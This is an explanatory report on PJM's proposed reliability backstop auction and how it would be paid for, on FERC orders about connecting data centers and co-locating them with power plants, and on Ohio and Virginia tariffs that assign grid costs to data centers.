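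A bank can lend more, and at a lower rate, against a steady income than against an auction price that has ranged from $28.92 to $333.44 within four years. The contract also shifts to customers the risk that politicians will extend the price cap, or that data centers won't arrive and prices will collapse. Customers would have to keep paying the contract price until 2043 even if much cheaper capacity became available.

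The plant's owner keeps some risks too. The contract doesn't cover energy sales, because PJM thought a broader contract would complicate its other markets and weaken plants' incentive to perform. The owner must also deliver the promised accredited megawatts even if PJM lowers the plant's rating, as it did for its reference gas plant before the December 2026 auction.

Whether $555 is enough depends heavily on the type of project. At PJM's discount rate of 9.5%, 15 years of payments at that price are worth about $1.6 million per accredited megawatt when the plant opens. At $3,000 per kilowatt and 79% accreditation, a gas plant costs about $3.8 million per accredited megawatt to build. The contract would cover only about two-fifths of that, and energy profits and earnings after 2043 would have to cover the rest. A plant that opened in June 2032 would get only 11 years of payments. This supports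 the view of Moses Sutton, the BNP Paribas analyst, that the price is probably too low for large gas plants. Upgrades to existing plants might need much less.

### From the White House request to the July filing

PJM's December 2025 auction fell about 6.6 GW short. In January 2026, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). PJM's board ordered a backstop purchase the same month, according to Energy Central's *PJM board calls for backstop auction in data center interconnection plan*.

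The White House wanted PJM to hold the auction by September 2026, but PJM's first detailed proposal, in April, scheduled it for March 2027. PJM planned to spend the six months before the auction helping data centers and developers find each other and sign private contracts. On 16 April, FERC's commissioners sharply criticized the delay, according to Energy Central's *PJM Continues Grasping at Straws on Reliability Shortfalls*. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said she was "perplexed" by the timetable.

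In May, PJM moved the auction to September and decided to run the matching process alongside it. PJM's board chair, Paula Conboy, said that waiting until 2027 would create "a heightened reliability risk" (Acharya, 2026, *PJM moves up 'backstop' reliability auction to September*).

PJM filed the plan with FERC on 31 July. Under the plan, PJM would have taken bids from 30 September to 21 October and named the winners a week before the next regular auction. FERC issued its decision on 29 September, the day before bidding was due to open.

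### FERC's objections and PJM's revision

FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months. According to Duwve (2026), an energy lawyer, FERC ordered written proceedings on how PJM would divide the cost, what would happen if a transmission owner left PJM, and how much collateral retail suppliers would have to post. FERC also encouraged PJM to save time by filing a new version. In *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, Howland (2026) reported that Swett criticized the situation at PJM.

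PJM filed its revision on 29 October. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes its answers to the three objections.

**Dividing the cost.** The July plan divided the cost among areas according to their large-load growth from 2026 to 2028 in PJM's January forecast. The revision measures growth from the actual 2026 summer peak, and utilities must report their firm large-load growth before bidding opens. For example, an area's data centers might have been forecast to grow from 1,000 MW to 1,600 MW. If they used 800 MW at the 2026 peak, and only enough projects to reach 1,300 MW are firm, the area's share is based on growth of 500 MW instead of 600 MW.

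This should reduce the chance that an area pays for speculative projects. But a project that is firm in March 2027 can still fail later. The Department of Energy told FERC that continuously tracking which projects open, shrink or get canceled could help assign costs to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). PJM has announced only the report before bidding, not continuous tracking.

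**Leaving PJM.** A contract that runs until 2043 could outlast a company's membership in PJM. If departing members could escape the charges, the remaining members would have to cover them. Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania has already threatened to pull his state out of PJM. Under the revision, a retail supplier that leaves PJM keeps paying for the rest of the term.

**Collateral from suppliers.** PJM needs some protection in case a supplier goes bankrupt while owing backstop charges, but posting collateral costs suppliers money, which they are likely to pass on to customers. The revision sets a lower, uniform collateral rate and changes the payment terms, which makes the plan cheaper for suppliers but leaves less money in reserve if one defaults. PJM's May proposal would spread an unpaid charge among the other suppliers paying for the backstop, in proportion to the data center load they served.

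Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026) judged that PJM had fixed all three problems largely as FERC suggested. PJM would take bids from 1 to 28 March, set the final target on 28 April and announce the winners on 10 May. FERC had not ruled on the revision by mid-November. It normally has 60 days to act on such a filing, which would give it until 28 December.

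### Who pays if the data centers never arrive

The winning plants would have contracts whether or not the data centers opened. PJM would bill the retail suppliers in the areas where it had expected growth, and those suppliers would try to recover the money from their customers. A developer that had canceled its data center would owe nothing under PJM's rules and would pay only if a state rule or its agreement with the utility required it.

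Suppose an area is responsible for 500 MW at $555 per megawatt-day and the regular price is $325. The contract adds $230 per megawatt-day, or about $42 million a year. If the data centers that were supposed to pay this extra charge don't come, lower demand could also push down the regular price. At a regular price of $175, the extra charge would rise to about $69 million a year.

Customers across PJM's territory would still gain overall from such a fall in the regular price, because a $150 reduction on about 138,000 MW saves more than $7 billion a year. But everyone who depends on the auction would share those savings, while the areas that had expected data centers would pay the extra backstop charge.

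Even if the data centers arrive, PJM can't make them pay. It sends the charge to retail suppliers, and states decide how regulated utilities divide costs among households, businesses and data centers. Utility Dive reported that PJM told FERC the plan relies on each state to decide which retail customers should pay. In May, PJM proposed to bill suppliers based on each utility's count of its large loads. Where a utility provided no count, PJM would have used the usual shares of peak demand, which include household demand.

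That month, PJM's board urged states to write protective rules quickly, but it was unclear how the states could confine the costs to data centers, according to Energy Central's *PJM accelerates backstop auction amid uncertainty over data center cost allocation*. Special rates for data centers are the main approach. In states without them, a charge PJM designed for large loads could end up on ordinary customers' bills.

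City-owned utilities and cooperatives also pose a difficulty because states generally don't set their rates. The July plan let some of them opt out if they couldn't assign the cost properly and had the support of the governor and the customers involved. PJM removed that option in October, which closes a possible loophole but leaves city governments and cooperative boards to protect their other customers.

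Private contracts avoid much of this trouble because a data center that signs directly with a power plant owes the money itself. PJM would subtract qualifying deals from its target. The contract must last at least five years, the plant must open by June 2032, and the data center must have a signed service agreement and expect to start using power by the 2028–29 delivery year.

Data centers have less reason to sign such contracts than PJM intended. PJM had proposed curtailing new large loads that lacked matching capacity before curtailing other customers, but FERC rejected most of that plan in October (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

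### How 6,800 MW could become 630 MW

PJM will recalculate the shortfall before it sets the final target. Jefferies estimated that the new figure could be as low as 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads.

A 4% cut in forecast peak demand would reduce the target by 91%. PJM needs about 0.94 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak demand, so reducing the shortfall by 6,200 MW requires the forecast to fall by about 6,600 MW, or 4% of the 165,954 MW peak that PJM expected for 2028. The target falls by a much larger percentage because it is a small difference between two large numbers.

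Underestimating demand would also change the target. If PJM cuts its forecast by 4% and demand then turns out to be 2% higher than the new forecast, the target rises by about 3,000 MW, from 630 MW to about 3,600 MW. PJM would be signing contracts that run until 2043 based on a target that an ordinary forecasting error could multiply several times.

The lower target greatly reduces what customers could lose. Buying 6,831 MW at $555 would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or nearly $21 billion over 15 years, close to the Natural Resources Defense Council's estimate of up to $20 billion. Buying 630 MW would cost about $128 million a year. These totals include the regular auction price, so only the remainder would be an added charge. If the auction price were $325, the added charge for the full 6,831 MW would be about $570 million a year.

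PJM could find it hard to buy exactly 630 MW because it won't accept part of an offer. If the best offer comes from a larger plant, PJM has to accept all of it or reject it. The draft rules let PJM exceed the target if that makes the purchase more efficient.

A small shortfall in 2028–29 would also weaken the original reason for rushing the purchase, though it was never likely to produce many new gas plants by then. PJM estimates that a new gas plant takes 44 months, so a project that was selected in May 2027 and then started work would open around January 2031. Batteries, upgrades and customers willing to cut their consumption might be ready sooner.

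The better argument for buying is that PJM may still be short of capacity in later years. For 2029–30, it needs about 9,500 MW more than it obtained for 2028–29. If the 2029–30 forecast also fell by 6,600 MW, the gap would still be about 3,300 MW, before counting any new supply or changes in plants' ratings. But many of the contracts would mainly pay for capacity in the 2030s, when PJM's forecasts are least certain.

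### The arguments over buying

PJM argues that it can't wait for private deals or a redesign of the regular market, because it could be 50 to 60 GW short within a decade. Even the original 6.8 GW purchase would cover only about an eighth of that. PJM accepts this and calls the backstop a one-time measure, not a long-term solution. The forecast shortage is a good reason to find new supply, but it doesn't show that PJM should choose the plants itself.

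Developers and large customers told PJM that they would rather make their own deals. PJM received about 450 responses when it asked the industry for information in the spring, and reported that an overwhelming majority on both sides were ready to start private matching. The companies that chose to reply may not be typical, but their preference makes sense. In a private contract, a data center company can choose the plant's location and decide what reliable power is worth to it, while a power producer can sell energy as well as capacity.

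Producers that own existing plants have less to gain. They can't sell those plants' capacity through the backstop, and in the regular auctions they would compete against new plants that have to offer at $0. That competition is one of the plan's benefits for customers, but filling the shortfall may not be enough to lower the regular auction price. PJM exceeded its requirement by 139 MW for 2026–27, and the price still reached the cap.

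Utilities worry about collecting charges for data centers that don't open. Howland reported that the consulting firm ICF thought the October revision reduced utilities' risks. Lower collateral and charges based on firm growth would help, but neither would give a utility the right to recover the money from a canceled project.

The Department of Energy supports an urgent purchase if large customers pay for it and can build or buy their own capacity instead. The Natural Resources Defense Council also favors making new data centers bring their own power. Tom Rutigliano, an advocate there, said that this "might be the single best thing" PJM could have done to stabilize the grid, but that PJM also needed to connect batteries and other projects faster.

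State consumer advocates are more concerned about paying to serve demand that may not appear. In November, they joined the market monitor in asking PJM to take data centers out of the regular auction. Their concern is also a reason to prefer private contracts for the backstop, since a data center that signs one takes on the risk itself. If PJM makes its own purchase, a smaller one would limit what households could lose, and the purchase would be safest in states that have already decided who will pay if a project fails.

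## Rules for connecting new data centers

A utility in PJM's territory generally has to connect a new data center even if the grid is short of capacity. Data centers also open much faster than the power plants needed to supply them. In 2026, PJM tried to require new data centers either to bring new supply or to lose power first in a shortage, but FERC rejected most of that plan in October. PJM now has detailed rules for data centers beside power plants, but few for other data centers.

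### Wait, bring supply or accept cuts

Making a data center wait until there is enough supply puts most of the cost on its owner, who loses income while the building stands idle and may build in another region instead. Existing customers avoid a higher capacity price and a greater risk of blackouts, though their area may lose tax revenue. Waiting doesn't get a power plant built, because an investor still has to decide that future demand justifies one.

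If a data center has to bring its own supply, its owner pays for a new plant, either by building it or by signing a long contract with a developer. The owner and the developer then carry the risk that turbines cost too much or that demand for AI falls. Other customers still face some risk, because the plant may open late or break down in an emergency. The supply also has to be new, because a data center that buys the output of an existing nuclear plant adds no power to the grid, and other customers have to replace the power it uses.

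In March 2026, the White House introduced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment by data center companies to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need. By August, 38 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a PJM filing (2026). PJM still wanted a rule of its own.

PJM could also connect a data center immediately, on the condition that it loses power first in a shortage. The owner pays for backup generators or loses computing time. Other customers are safer from blackouts as long as the data center switches off, but their bills may still rise. If PJM counts the data center's demand in the capacity auction, that demand raises the price as much as it would without the condition.

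### The market monitor's request

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, proposed making large loads such as data centers wait in a queue. On 25 November 2025, it asked FERC to rule that PJM had the authority to add new data centers only when it could serve them reliably. This meant having enough capacity as well as enough transmission, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026).

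FERC unanimously denied the complaint on 23 March 2026. The monitor had to prove that PJM's rules were unjust or that PJM was breaking them, and FERC found that it had proved neither. National reliability standards require PJM to determine how much capacity it needs and identify any shortfall, but not to fix one, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). FERC called the issues "very important" and said it was considering them in other cases. It didn't decide whether a waiting rule would be lawful if PJM proposed one.

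Consumer advocates from Pennsylvania, Maryland, Illinois, Delaware and Ohio supported the monitor. They argued that PJM's reviews of connection requests were little more than a formality if PJM could never refuse one. Plant owners and data center companies opposed the complaint. So did the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club, which thought it was too vague and feared it would intrude on the states' authority. Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania agreed that PJM had no way to control the pace of growth, but he didn't want it to ration connections. He preferred faster construction and incentives for data centers to use less power.

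### Data centers beside power plants

Some developers want to connect data centers on a power plant's side of its grid connection, an arrangement called co-location. The data center can take power directly from the plant but may still draw on the grid when the plant breaks down. PJM had no clear rules for this, and the companies that own its transmission lines handled such projects differently from each other. FERC opened an inquiry in February 2025 and on 18 December found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable, according to Troutman Energy Report. FERC (2025) said new rules would protect consumers and speed up investment in large loads.

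FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) requires whoever buys transmission for a co-located data center to choose one of three services:

| Service | What the data center can draw from the grid | Capacity charge |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | All the power it needs, once any new lines are finished | Yes |
| Firm contract demand | Up to a reserved amount | Yes |
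| Non-firm contract demand | Power only when the lines have room and there is no emergency | No |

Suppose a 500 MW data center gets 400 MW of its power from a plant next to it. The data center could reserve 100 MW of firm service, and PJM would not have to serve it above that amount, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*. If the plant broke down, automatic equipment would have to keep the data center from drawing more than 100 MW from the grid. Both contract demand services require such equipment and a separate meter, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

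A data center that wants full network service can also connect before the new lines are ready. Until then, PJM can cut the data center's power ahead of a grid emergency, and the data center pays the normal transmission rate but no capacity charge, according to the National Law Review.

FERC also addressed some of the costs that co-location can shift to other customers. All co-located data centers must help pay for the services that continuously balance supply and demand and restart the grid after a blackout. According to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, the owner of an existing plant must pay for any transmission upgrades needed because its output is diverted to a data center, and can't divert that output until the upgrades are in service. This requirement protects the transmission lines but doesn't replace the generating capacity that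 other customers lose.

A customer with an on-site generator could subtract that generator's power from its demand before PJM calculated its transmission charges, with no limit on the amount. This made sense for rooftop solar panels, but if a data center subtracted 300 MW and its generators failed, the grid might suddenly have to supply power that nobody had planned or paid for.

On 18 June 2026, FERC approved a 50 MW limit on the amount of demand a customer could subtract, whereas PJM had wanted the limit to apply to the size of the generators, according to the National Law Review. FERC also extended the new transmission services to customers with on-site generation. Commissioner Judy Chang agreed with the decision but worried that data centers drawing little from the grid would contribute too little to its cost. FERC put off deciding whether to add a charge for relying on the grid until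 it has seen how companies use the new services.

### The June 2026 order on other large loads

On the same day, FERC turned to large loads that aren't beside a power plant. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) found that PJM's rules for serving these customers also appeared unjust, and required PJM to defend them or propose changes. FERC issued similar orders to the five other regional grid operators under its authority. The orders cover customers of 50 MW or more that connect to lines above 69 kilovolts.

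FERC wants grid operators to study a large load's request for transmission service within 60 to 90 days and to offer services that suit customers willing to cut their electricity use, according to *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case. FERC also wants applicants to disclose any similar requests they have made elsewhere, which would help PJM find duplicates in its demand forecast.

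FERC also wants each large load's transmission customer, often the local utility, to sign a cost recovery agreement backed by financial security. Without this agreement, if a utility spends $100 million on lines for a data center that never opens, other customers may have to pay for the lines. The agreement would guarantee a minimum contribution, but the amount is still undecided.

Consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC hadn't said how to divide the cost of grid upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). They have a point. A guarantee in case a data center never opens is valuable, but it doesn't settle how much the data center should pay if it does open. The Department of Energy had suggested charging large loads for all the upgrades they need.

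The department had argued that FERC could regulate how large loads connect to the high-voltage grid. FERC declined to claim that authority. It relied instead on its existing authority over transmission service and left retail rates to the states. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would go further "if our hand is forced". The same division between federal and state authority caused problems for PJM's own plan four months later.

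### PJM's "connect and manage" plan

In January 2026, PJM (2026) announced that its board wanted to give data centers two options. They could bring their own generation, with a faster connection process for the plants, or they could connect on the condition that PJM could curtail their power use. PJM called the second option "connect and manage" and later renamed it Interim Resource Adequacy Service. It filed the details with FERC on 13 August.

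The plan applied to customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site. PJM would have counted a company's facilities within a mile of each other as one site, making it harder to avoid the rule by splitting up a campus. PJM could have curtailed only demand added after 1 June 2027. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) gives the example of a 30 MW site that grows to 60 MW, of which 30 MW would count as new. The plan left out areas where utilities provide their own capacity instead of using the auction.

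**How much PJM could cut.** PJM could make these cuts only in years when its auctions had not secured enough supply, and only up to the size of the shortfall. If it was 6,800 MW short and 10,000 MW of new large load had no matching supply, PJM would have assigned each area a cut of up to 68% of its share of that load. If only 4,000 MW had no matching supply, PJM could have cut all of it, but everyone would still have shared the remaining 2,800 MW of the shortage.

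PJM would have ordered cuts to data centers' power when it expected too little supply to maintain its reserves or keep critical lines within their limits. It would have told the local utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility would have had 10 minutes to do it. The state and the utility would have chosen which customers to cut. According to PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), these cuts would have come before the demand response that PJM buys from other customers, and long before blackouts. A data center could have kept running on backup generators where its permits allowed.

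PJM also proposed to pay data centers for each cut, at half the rate it uses in its most serious emergencies. Other customers in the area would have covered the cost. But PJM would have added the demand it cut back in when calculating future capacity charges, so a data center couldn't have lowered those charges by switching off. Its owner could reasonably object to helping pay for capacity while being first to lose power. FERC's interim service for co-located data centers avoids this problem because it has no capacity charge.

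A data center could avoid the cuts if its supplier arranged enough new accredited capacity. At PJM's 2028–29 ratio of 0.94, a 200 MW data center would have needed 188 MW of this capacity. A gas plant accredited at 79% of its full capacity would have to be about 238 MW to provide that.

PJM defined new supply much as it did for its emergency purchase, so a plant didn't count if its owner had postponed closing it. The new capacity also had to stay in PJM's auctions for ten years and accept whatever price the auctions set, which would have helped hold prices down for others.

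The exemption still left some risk with other customers. As in the emergency purchase, the plant could be anywhere in PJM's territory, even if the lines between it and the data center later filled up. If the plant broke down in an emergency, its owner would have faced PJM's usual penalties, but the data center would have kept its exemption. PJM also planned to lock in the plant's accredited value in the first year, so a later downgrade wouldn't have required the data center to find more supply.

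This would help only if new plants could connect quickly. In June, FERC approved a fast track for projects of at least 250 MW that can open within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). PJM will consider up to ten requests a year for two years. If 20 projects of the minimum size succeeded, they would add 5 GW before accreditation, about a sixth of the 30 GW of data center growth that PJM forecast for 2024 to 2030.

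### How far data centers can cut their use

The plan would have required large cuts, but probably not for many hours. PJM used demand response on 15 days in 2025 and 2026. If it had instead cut power to data centers for six hours on each of those days, the cuts would have totaled 90 hours, or about 0.5% of the two years. The larger shortages forecast for later years would require more hours of cuts.

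For most data centers, the simplest way to respond would be to run backup generators. They could also delay computing, which is easier when training an AI model than when running an online service that people are using. Either way, PJM needs to know that the demand will disappear within minutes, even in the heat or cold that has put the grid under stress.

PJM's experience with other customers gives some reason for caution. In 2025–26, customers that PJM paid to cut their use performed worse than PJM expected, despite stricter testing, according to a FERC order (2026). Those customers include factories and other businesses, so the result is only weak evidence about data centers. A large data center with well-maintained generators might do better. Ordering large customers onto backup generators as a last resort is also untested in PJM.

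Fuel supplies and pollution limits could restrict how long the generators run. A data center that can switch off for six hours may not be able to do so every day of a two-week cold spell.

### Why FERC rejected most of the plan

FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, including the curtailment service and the rules on bringing new supply. Howland reported that FERC objected that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory.

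PJM had tried to avoid the first problem by arguing that it would only tell a utility how much power to cut, while the state decided which customers to cut and how to share the costs. It called this "cooperative federalism". But states generally decide whether one group of retail customers should lose power before the others. PJM would still have made that decision itself, and utilities would have needed a program to carry it out.

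The cutoff date helps explain the second objection. A 60 MW data center that opened in May 2027 would have kept ordinary service, while an identical one that opened in July could have lost power first, even if neither had brought any supply. PJM answered that new large loads were a separate class of customer because they were driving the shortage, and that they could avoid the cuts by adding capacity.

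PJM also pointed out that FERC had approved a curtailable service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, a neighboring grid. FERC had also required PJM to offer curtailable services to co-located data centers. But customers choose those services, accepting less certain delivery, sometimes in exchange for a lower charge. PJM would have imposed curtailable service on every new large load that lacked matching supply. A voluntary service might therefore have a better chance of FERC approval, but fewer data centers would use it.

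FERC kept two small pieces of the plan, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). One may have been the proposed registry of large loads, which would record each site's size, opening date and backup generation. PJM had told FERC that the registry could work without the other changes, and PJM's members strongly supported it.

SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) noted that the decision leaves the question of cutting power to data centers largely to the states. New Jersey's utility regulator had warned in the monitor's case that state action wouldn't be enough, because a large load in one state affects prices and reliability in the others. New Jersey, for example, can't curtail data centers in Virginia if Virginia doesn't.

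### A single review for data centers and power plants

PJM responded to FERC's June order on 16 November, after asking for more time. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed studying large loads and power plants in a single one-year review. Currently, a data center applies to the local utility, and PJM studies new power plants separately.

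Studying a proposed data center and a nearby power plant together could save money. If a developer plans a 300 MW data center near a proposed 300 MW plant, separate studies might call for one new line to bring power into the area and another to carry the plant's power out. A joint study could show that the grid needs much less new equipment, because most of the power would stay nearby. The Department of Energy made a similar argument when it asked FERC to act on large loads.

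One year would be at the short end of the one to two years PJM now expects its power plant studies to take, but at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for data centers. PJM would have to persuade FERC that the better information is worth the delay.

A joint study also wouldn't make gas plants as quick to build as data centers. If one of each were approved on the same day, the data center could still open more than two years earlier. Unless a rule required the data center to wait or accept curtailment, everyone would share the risk of a power shortage until the plant opened.

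### The dispute over the December 2026 auction

PJM's August plan also proposed leaving new large loads out of the capacity auction's demand curve unless they had matching supply, starting with the auction for 2029–30. PJM withdrew this proposal after FERC rejected the rest of the plan, according to *PJM capacity auction opens December 9* (Liu, 2026).

There was a good reason to drop the proposal to leave data centers out of the demand PJM plans for. PJM had told FERC that the change depended on the rules for bringing new supply. The change would also have made more sense if PJM could curtail data centers. Otherwise, PJM would have planned for less demand than it had to serve, and any resulting shortage could have affected every customer.

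The change might not have lowered the price much anyway. PJM planned to exclude only large-load growth beyond the forecast it had used for the July auction. The forecast peak has since risen by about 6,000 MW. Even if all of that increase came from new data centers and PJM excluded it, the requirement would be about 153,200 MW, roughly 4,000 MW more than PJM obtained in July. Unless supply grew, the price would probably still reach the cap.

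Consumer advocates want a larger change. In November, they and the market monitor asked PJM to delay the auction, arguing that it threatened reliability as well as household budgets (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM's board refused on 25 November. Two days later, the advocates for Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC to postpone the auction and keep the current price limits when it takes place. They also asked FERC to remove large data center loads from the forecast and have PJM buy capacity for those loads separately.

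The monitor estimates that running the auction on the current forecast will add $5 billion to $10 billion in costs because of data centers. This seems plausible given the price limits. If PJM bought as much capacity as it did in July, the total would be about $17.1 billion at the cap and $9.2 billion at the floor, a difference of $7.9 billion. The saving could be larger if PJM also bought less capacity.

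PJM replied to FERC on 30 November that every forecast is uncertain and that the advocates hadn't shown this one was unreliable enough to justify a delay. Its board had said that only FERC could postpone the auction, and that states generally decide how to assign wholesale costs to data centers. *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (Focal News, 2026) reported that PJM also cited the price cap and the disruption a delay would cause.

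The advocates answered that the cap limits the price of each megawatt but not the number of megawatts PJM buys. This argument is weak while capacity is scarce. In July, PJM bought all but 77 MW of the year-round capacity on offer, so a higher forecast could have made it buy little more. A better argument is that a much lower forecast could bring the price down from the cap.

The advocates are also right that timing matters, because court rulings and FERC's past practice make it hard to rerun an auction or order refunds once the results are final. A short delay would be worthwhile if FERC were likely to change how PJM counts data centers. Otherwise, it would give developers less notice before the delivery year and make them less certain about the rules.

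Removing the data centers would still leave PJM to supply them. The separate purchase that the advocates want doesn't exist yet, and PJM's emergency purchase won't start before March 2027. If the data centers opened before PJM had bought capacity for them, households might pay less but face a greater risk of blackouts.

As of 6 December, FERC hadn't ruled on the request for a delay. The advocates had asked for a decision by 8 December, but FERC gave other parties until 17 December to respond, two days after bidding closes. Unless FERC acts sooner, PJM will open the auction on 9 December with data centers still in the forecast and publish the results on 22 December.

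## How states and utilities divide the costs

After PJM charges retail suppliers for capacity and transmission, state regulators decide how much households, businesses and data centers each pay in regulated rates. Ohio and Virginia have created separate rates for data centers, mainly so that other customers don't pay for lines and substations that only a data center needs. These rates do much less about high capacity prices, and a state can't use them to charge a data center in another state.

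### How a commission divides a utility's costs

A utility shows the state commission its total cost of serving customers, including a return on its investments. The commission groups customers into classes and assigns part of the total to each. For Dominion, the shares depend on how much energy each class uses and how much it adds to peak demand, according to E3 (2026), which recalculated the utility's past rates without data center growth. The commission then sets charges that should bring in each class's share.

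Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year, and the commission divides $600 million by peak demand and $400 million by energy use:

| Class | Share of peak | Share of energy | Cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 45% | 35% | 410 |
| Other businesses | 35% | 35% | 350 |
| Data centers | 20% | 30% | 240 |

Data centers run day and night, so their share of energy use is larger than their share of peak demand. They would pay $200 million if the commission divided all the costs by peak demand and $300 million if it divided them by energy use. Neither method is simply correct, because the same power plant helps meet the peak and produces energy all year.

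Data center growth can raise household bills even while households' share of the utility's costs falls. If new data centers push those costs from $1 billion to $1.15 billion and the households' share drops from 41% to 38%, households pay $437 million, which is $27 million more than before.

### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

Central Ohio used about 4,000 MW at its peak in 2023. According to an AEP executive's testimony reported by States Newsroom, AEP Ohio had signed agreements to connect another 4,000 MW of data centers by 2030, and developers had proposed 30,000 MW more. The utility stopped signing new data center agreements in the area and in May 2024 asked the Ohio commission for special rates.

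Two groups then offered rival settlements. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, signed one with several power suppliers and a manufacturers' group. AEP Ohio signed the other with the staff of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart. The commission chose AEP Ohio's version on 9 July 2025. It explained in *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025) that the terms would protect other customers from paying for lines that data centers didn't fully use.

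The tariff covers new data centers larger than 25 MW. The law firm Vorys lists its main terms:

- **Minimum payment:** up to 85% of the capacity in the contract, compared with 65% under the old rate. Smaller data centers get more flexibility.
- **Length:** up to four years to build up to full use, then at least eight more years.
- **Collateral:** more than before, unless the company has both a strong credit rating and cash worth over ten times the collateral.
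- **Exit fee:** three years of minimum charges.

A data center with a 200 MW contract would pay for at least 170 MW once it has finished building up, even if it used only 100 MW. At an illustrative delivery charge of $8 per kilowatt a month, that minimum would be $1.36 million a month, and the exit fee would be about $49 million. In the first four years, the share of contracted capacity on which it pays rises from 50% to 65%, 80% and then 90%, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*. A company that wants to leave after the eighth year can pay the fee or give three years' notice.

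The tariff cut AEP Ohio's forecast of large loads by more than half. Its effect on other customers' rates will take longer to appear, since data centers that signed in 2025 may not reach full payments until 2029. The contracts last only 12 years, while customers pay for transmission lines over several decades. If a data center leaves in year 13 and nobody takes its place, other customers will have to pay the remaining cost of the lines.

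### Dominion's new rate class in Virginia

In an order on 25 November 2025, Virginia's State Corporation Commission created a separate rate class, GS-5, for Dominion's largest customers. It covers customers of at least 25 MW whose average use is at least 75% of their peak. In practice, these are mostly data centers. The same order approved a rate increase that added $16 a month to a typical household bill, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers*.

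From January 2027, these customers must sign 14-year contracts. They must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, and at least 60% of the generating capacity. AEP Ohio's tariff has no minimum for generation because the company doesn't own power plants to serve its customers. Dominion does, so Virginia can also recover part of a new plant's cost from a data center that uses less power than it promised.

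The order didn't settle how much of Dominion's generation costs the new class should pay. In *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025), the Southern Environmental Law Center welcomed a requirement that Dominion move away from its current method of dividing costs. Clean Virginia complained in *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) that the commission had only asked for a plan, which it would consider in the 2027 rate case.

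The choice of method could noticeably affect customers' bills. In February 2026, a state senator asked the Virginia State Corporation Commission what legislation to change the split would do. The commission's *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026) estimated that a household using 1,000 kWh would save about $5.52 a month in 2027. Real Radio 804, a Richmond station, reported a nearly identical figure, just over 3% of a $170 bill. The largest users' bills would rise by 15%. The savings would come entirely from moving costs between customer classes, not from reducing what Dominion spends.

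The argument moved to transmission in July 2026, when Dominion asked to recover $1.5 billion through its annual transmission charge. *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation* (DiGangi, 2026) quotes a commission attorney, Andrew Major, who saw "a glaring cross-class subsidization" in favor of new large customers under any of the proposed methods. Dominion first requested an increase of $2.90 a month for the average customer. It cut this to $0.94 after recalculating the split and accounting for GS-5, the new customer class, according to States Newsroom's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026). The $1.96 difference is the best early evidence of how much the new class saves households, though it also reflects the change of formula.

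The commission went further on 31 July, telling Dominion to write a policy under which data centers would pay up front for any part of the cost of their substations and lines to the main grid that their regular transmission charges won't cover. If a connection costs $60 million and those charges will recover $40 million, the data center would pay the other $20 million at the start. Aton (2026) reported in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* that the decision should shift hundreds of millions of dollars in costs away from the public, but that later cases would settle the details.

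The cost of lines farther from the data center is harder to divide, because those lines serve many customers. One is Valley Link, a planned 115-mile line that will carry more power toward Northern Virginia. The commission said it might later charge the cost of such projects to the whole GS-5 class, or add it to the up-front payments, but wanted "a more deliberate approach" first. The Piedmont Environmental Council, which took part in the case, pointed out that these lines cost billions of dollars and that the order also leaves out Dominion's proposed gas plants.

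Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition said the order would continue a trend in which households bear a declining share of transmission costs. That may be true, but household bills can still rise if total transmission costs grow enough. Microsoft kept open its right to appeal, with a deadline in November, and Dominion had until October to propose the new policy, according to *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision* (DiGangi, 2026).

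### Special contracts

A public tariff applies the same terms to every data center in a class. Utilities can also negotiate a separate contract with one customer, and commissions often let them keep the terms confidential. Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School argued in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) that utilities can use these contracts to attract data centers at other customers' expense.

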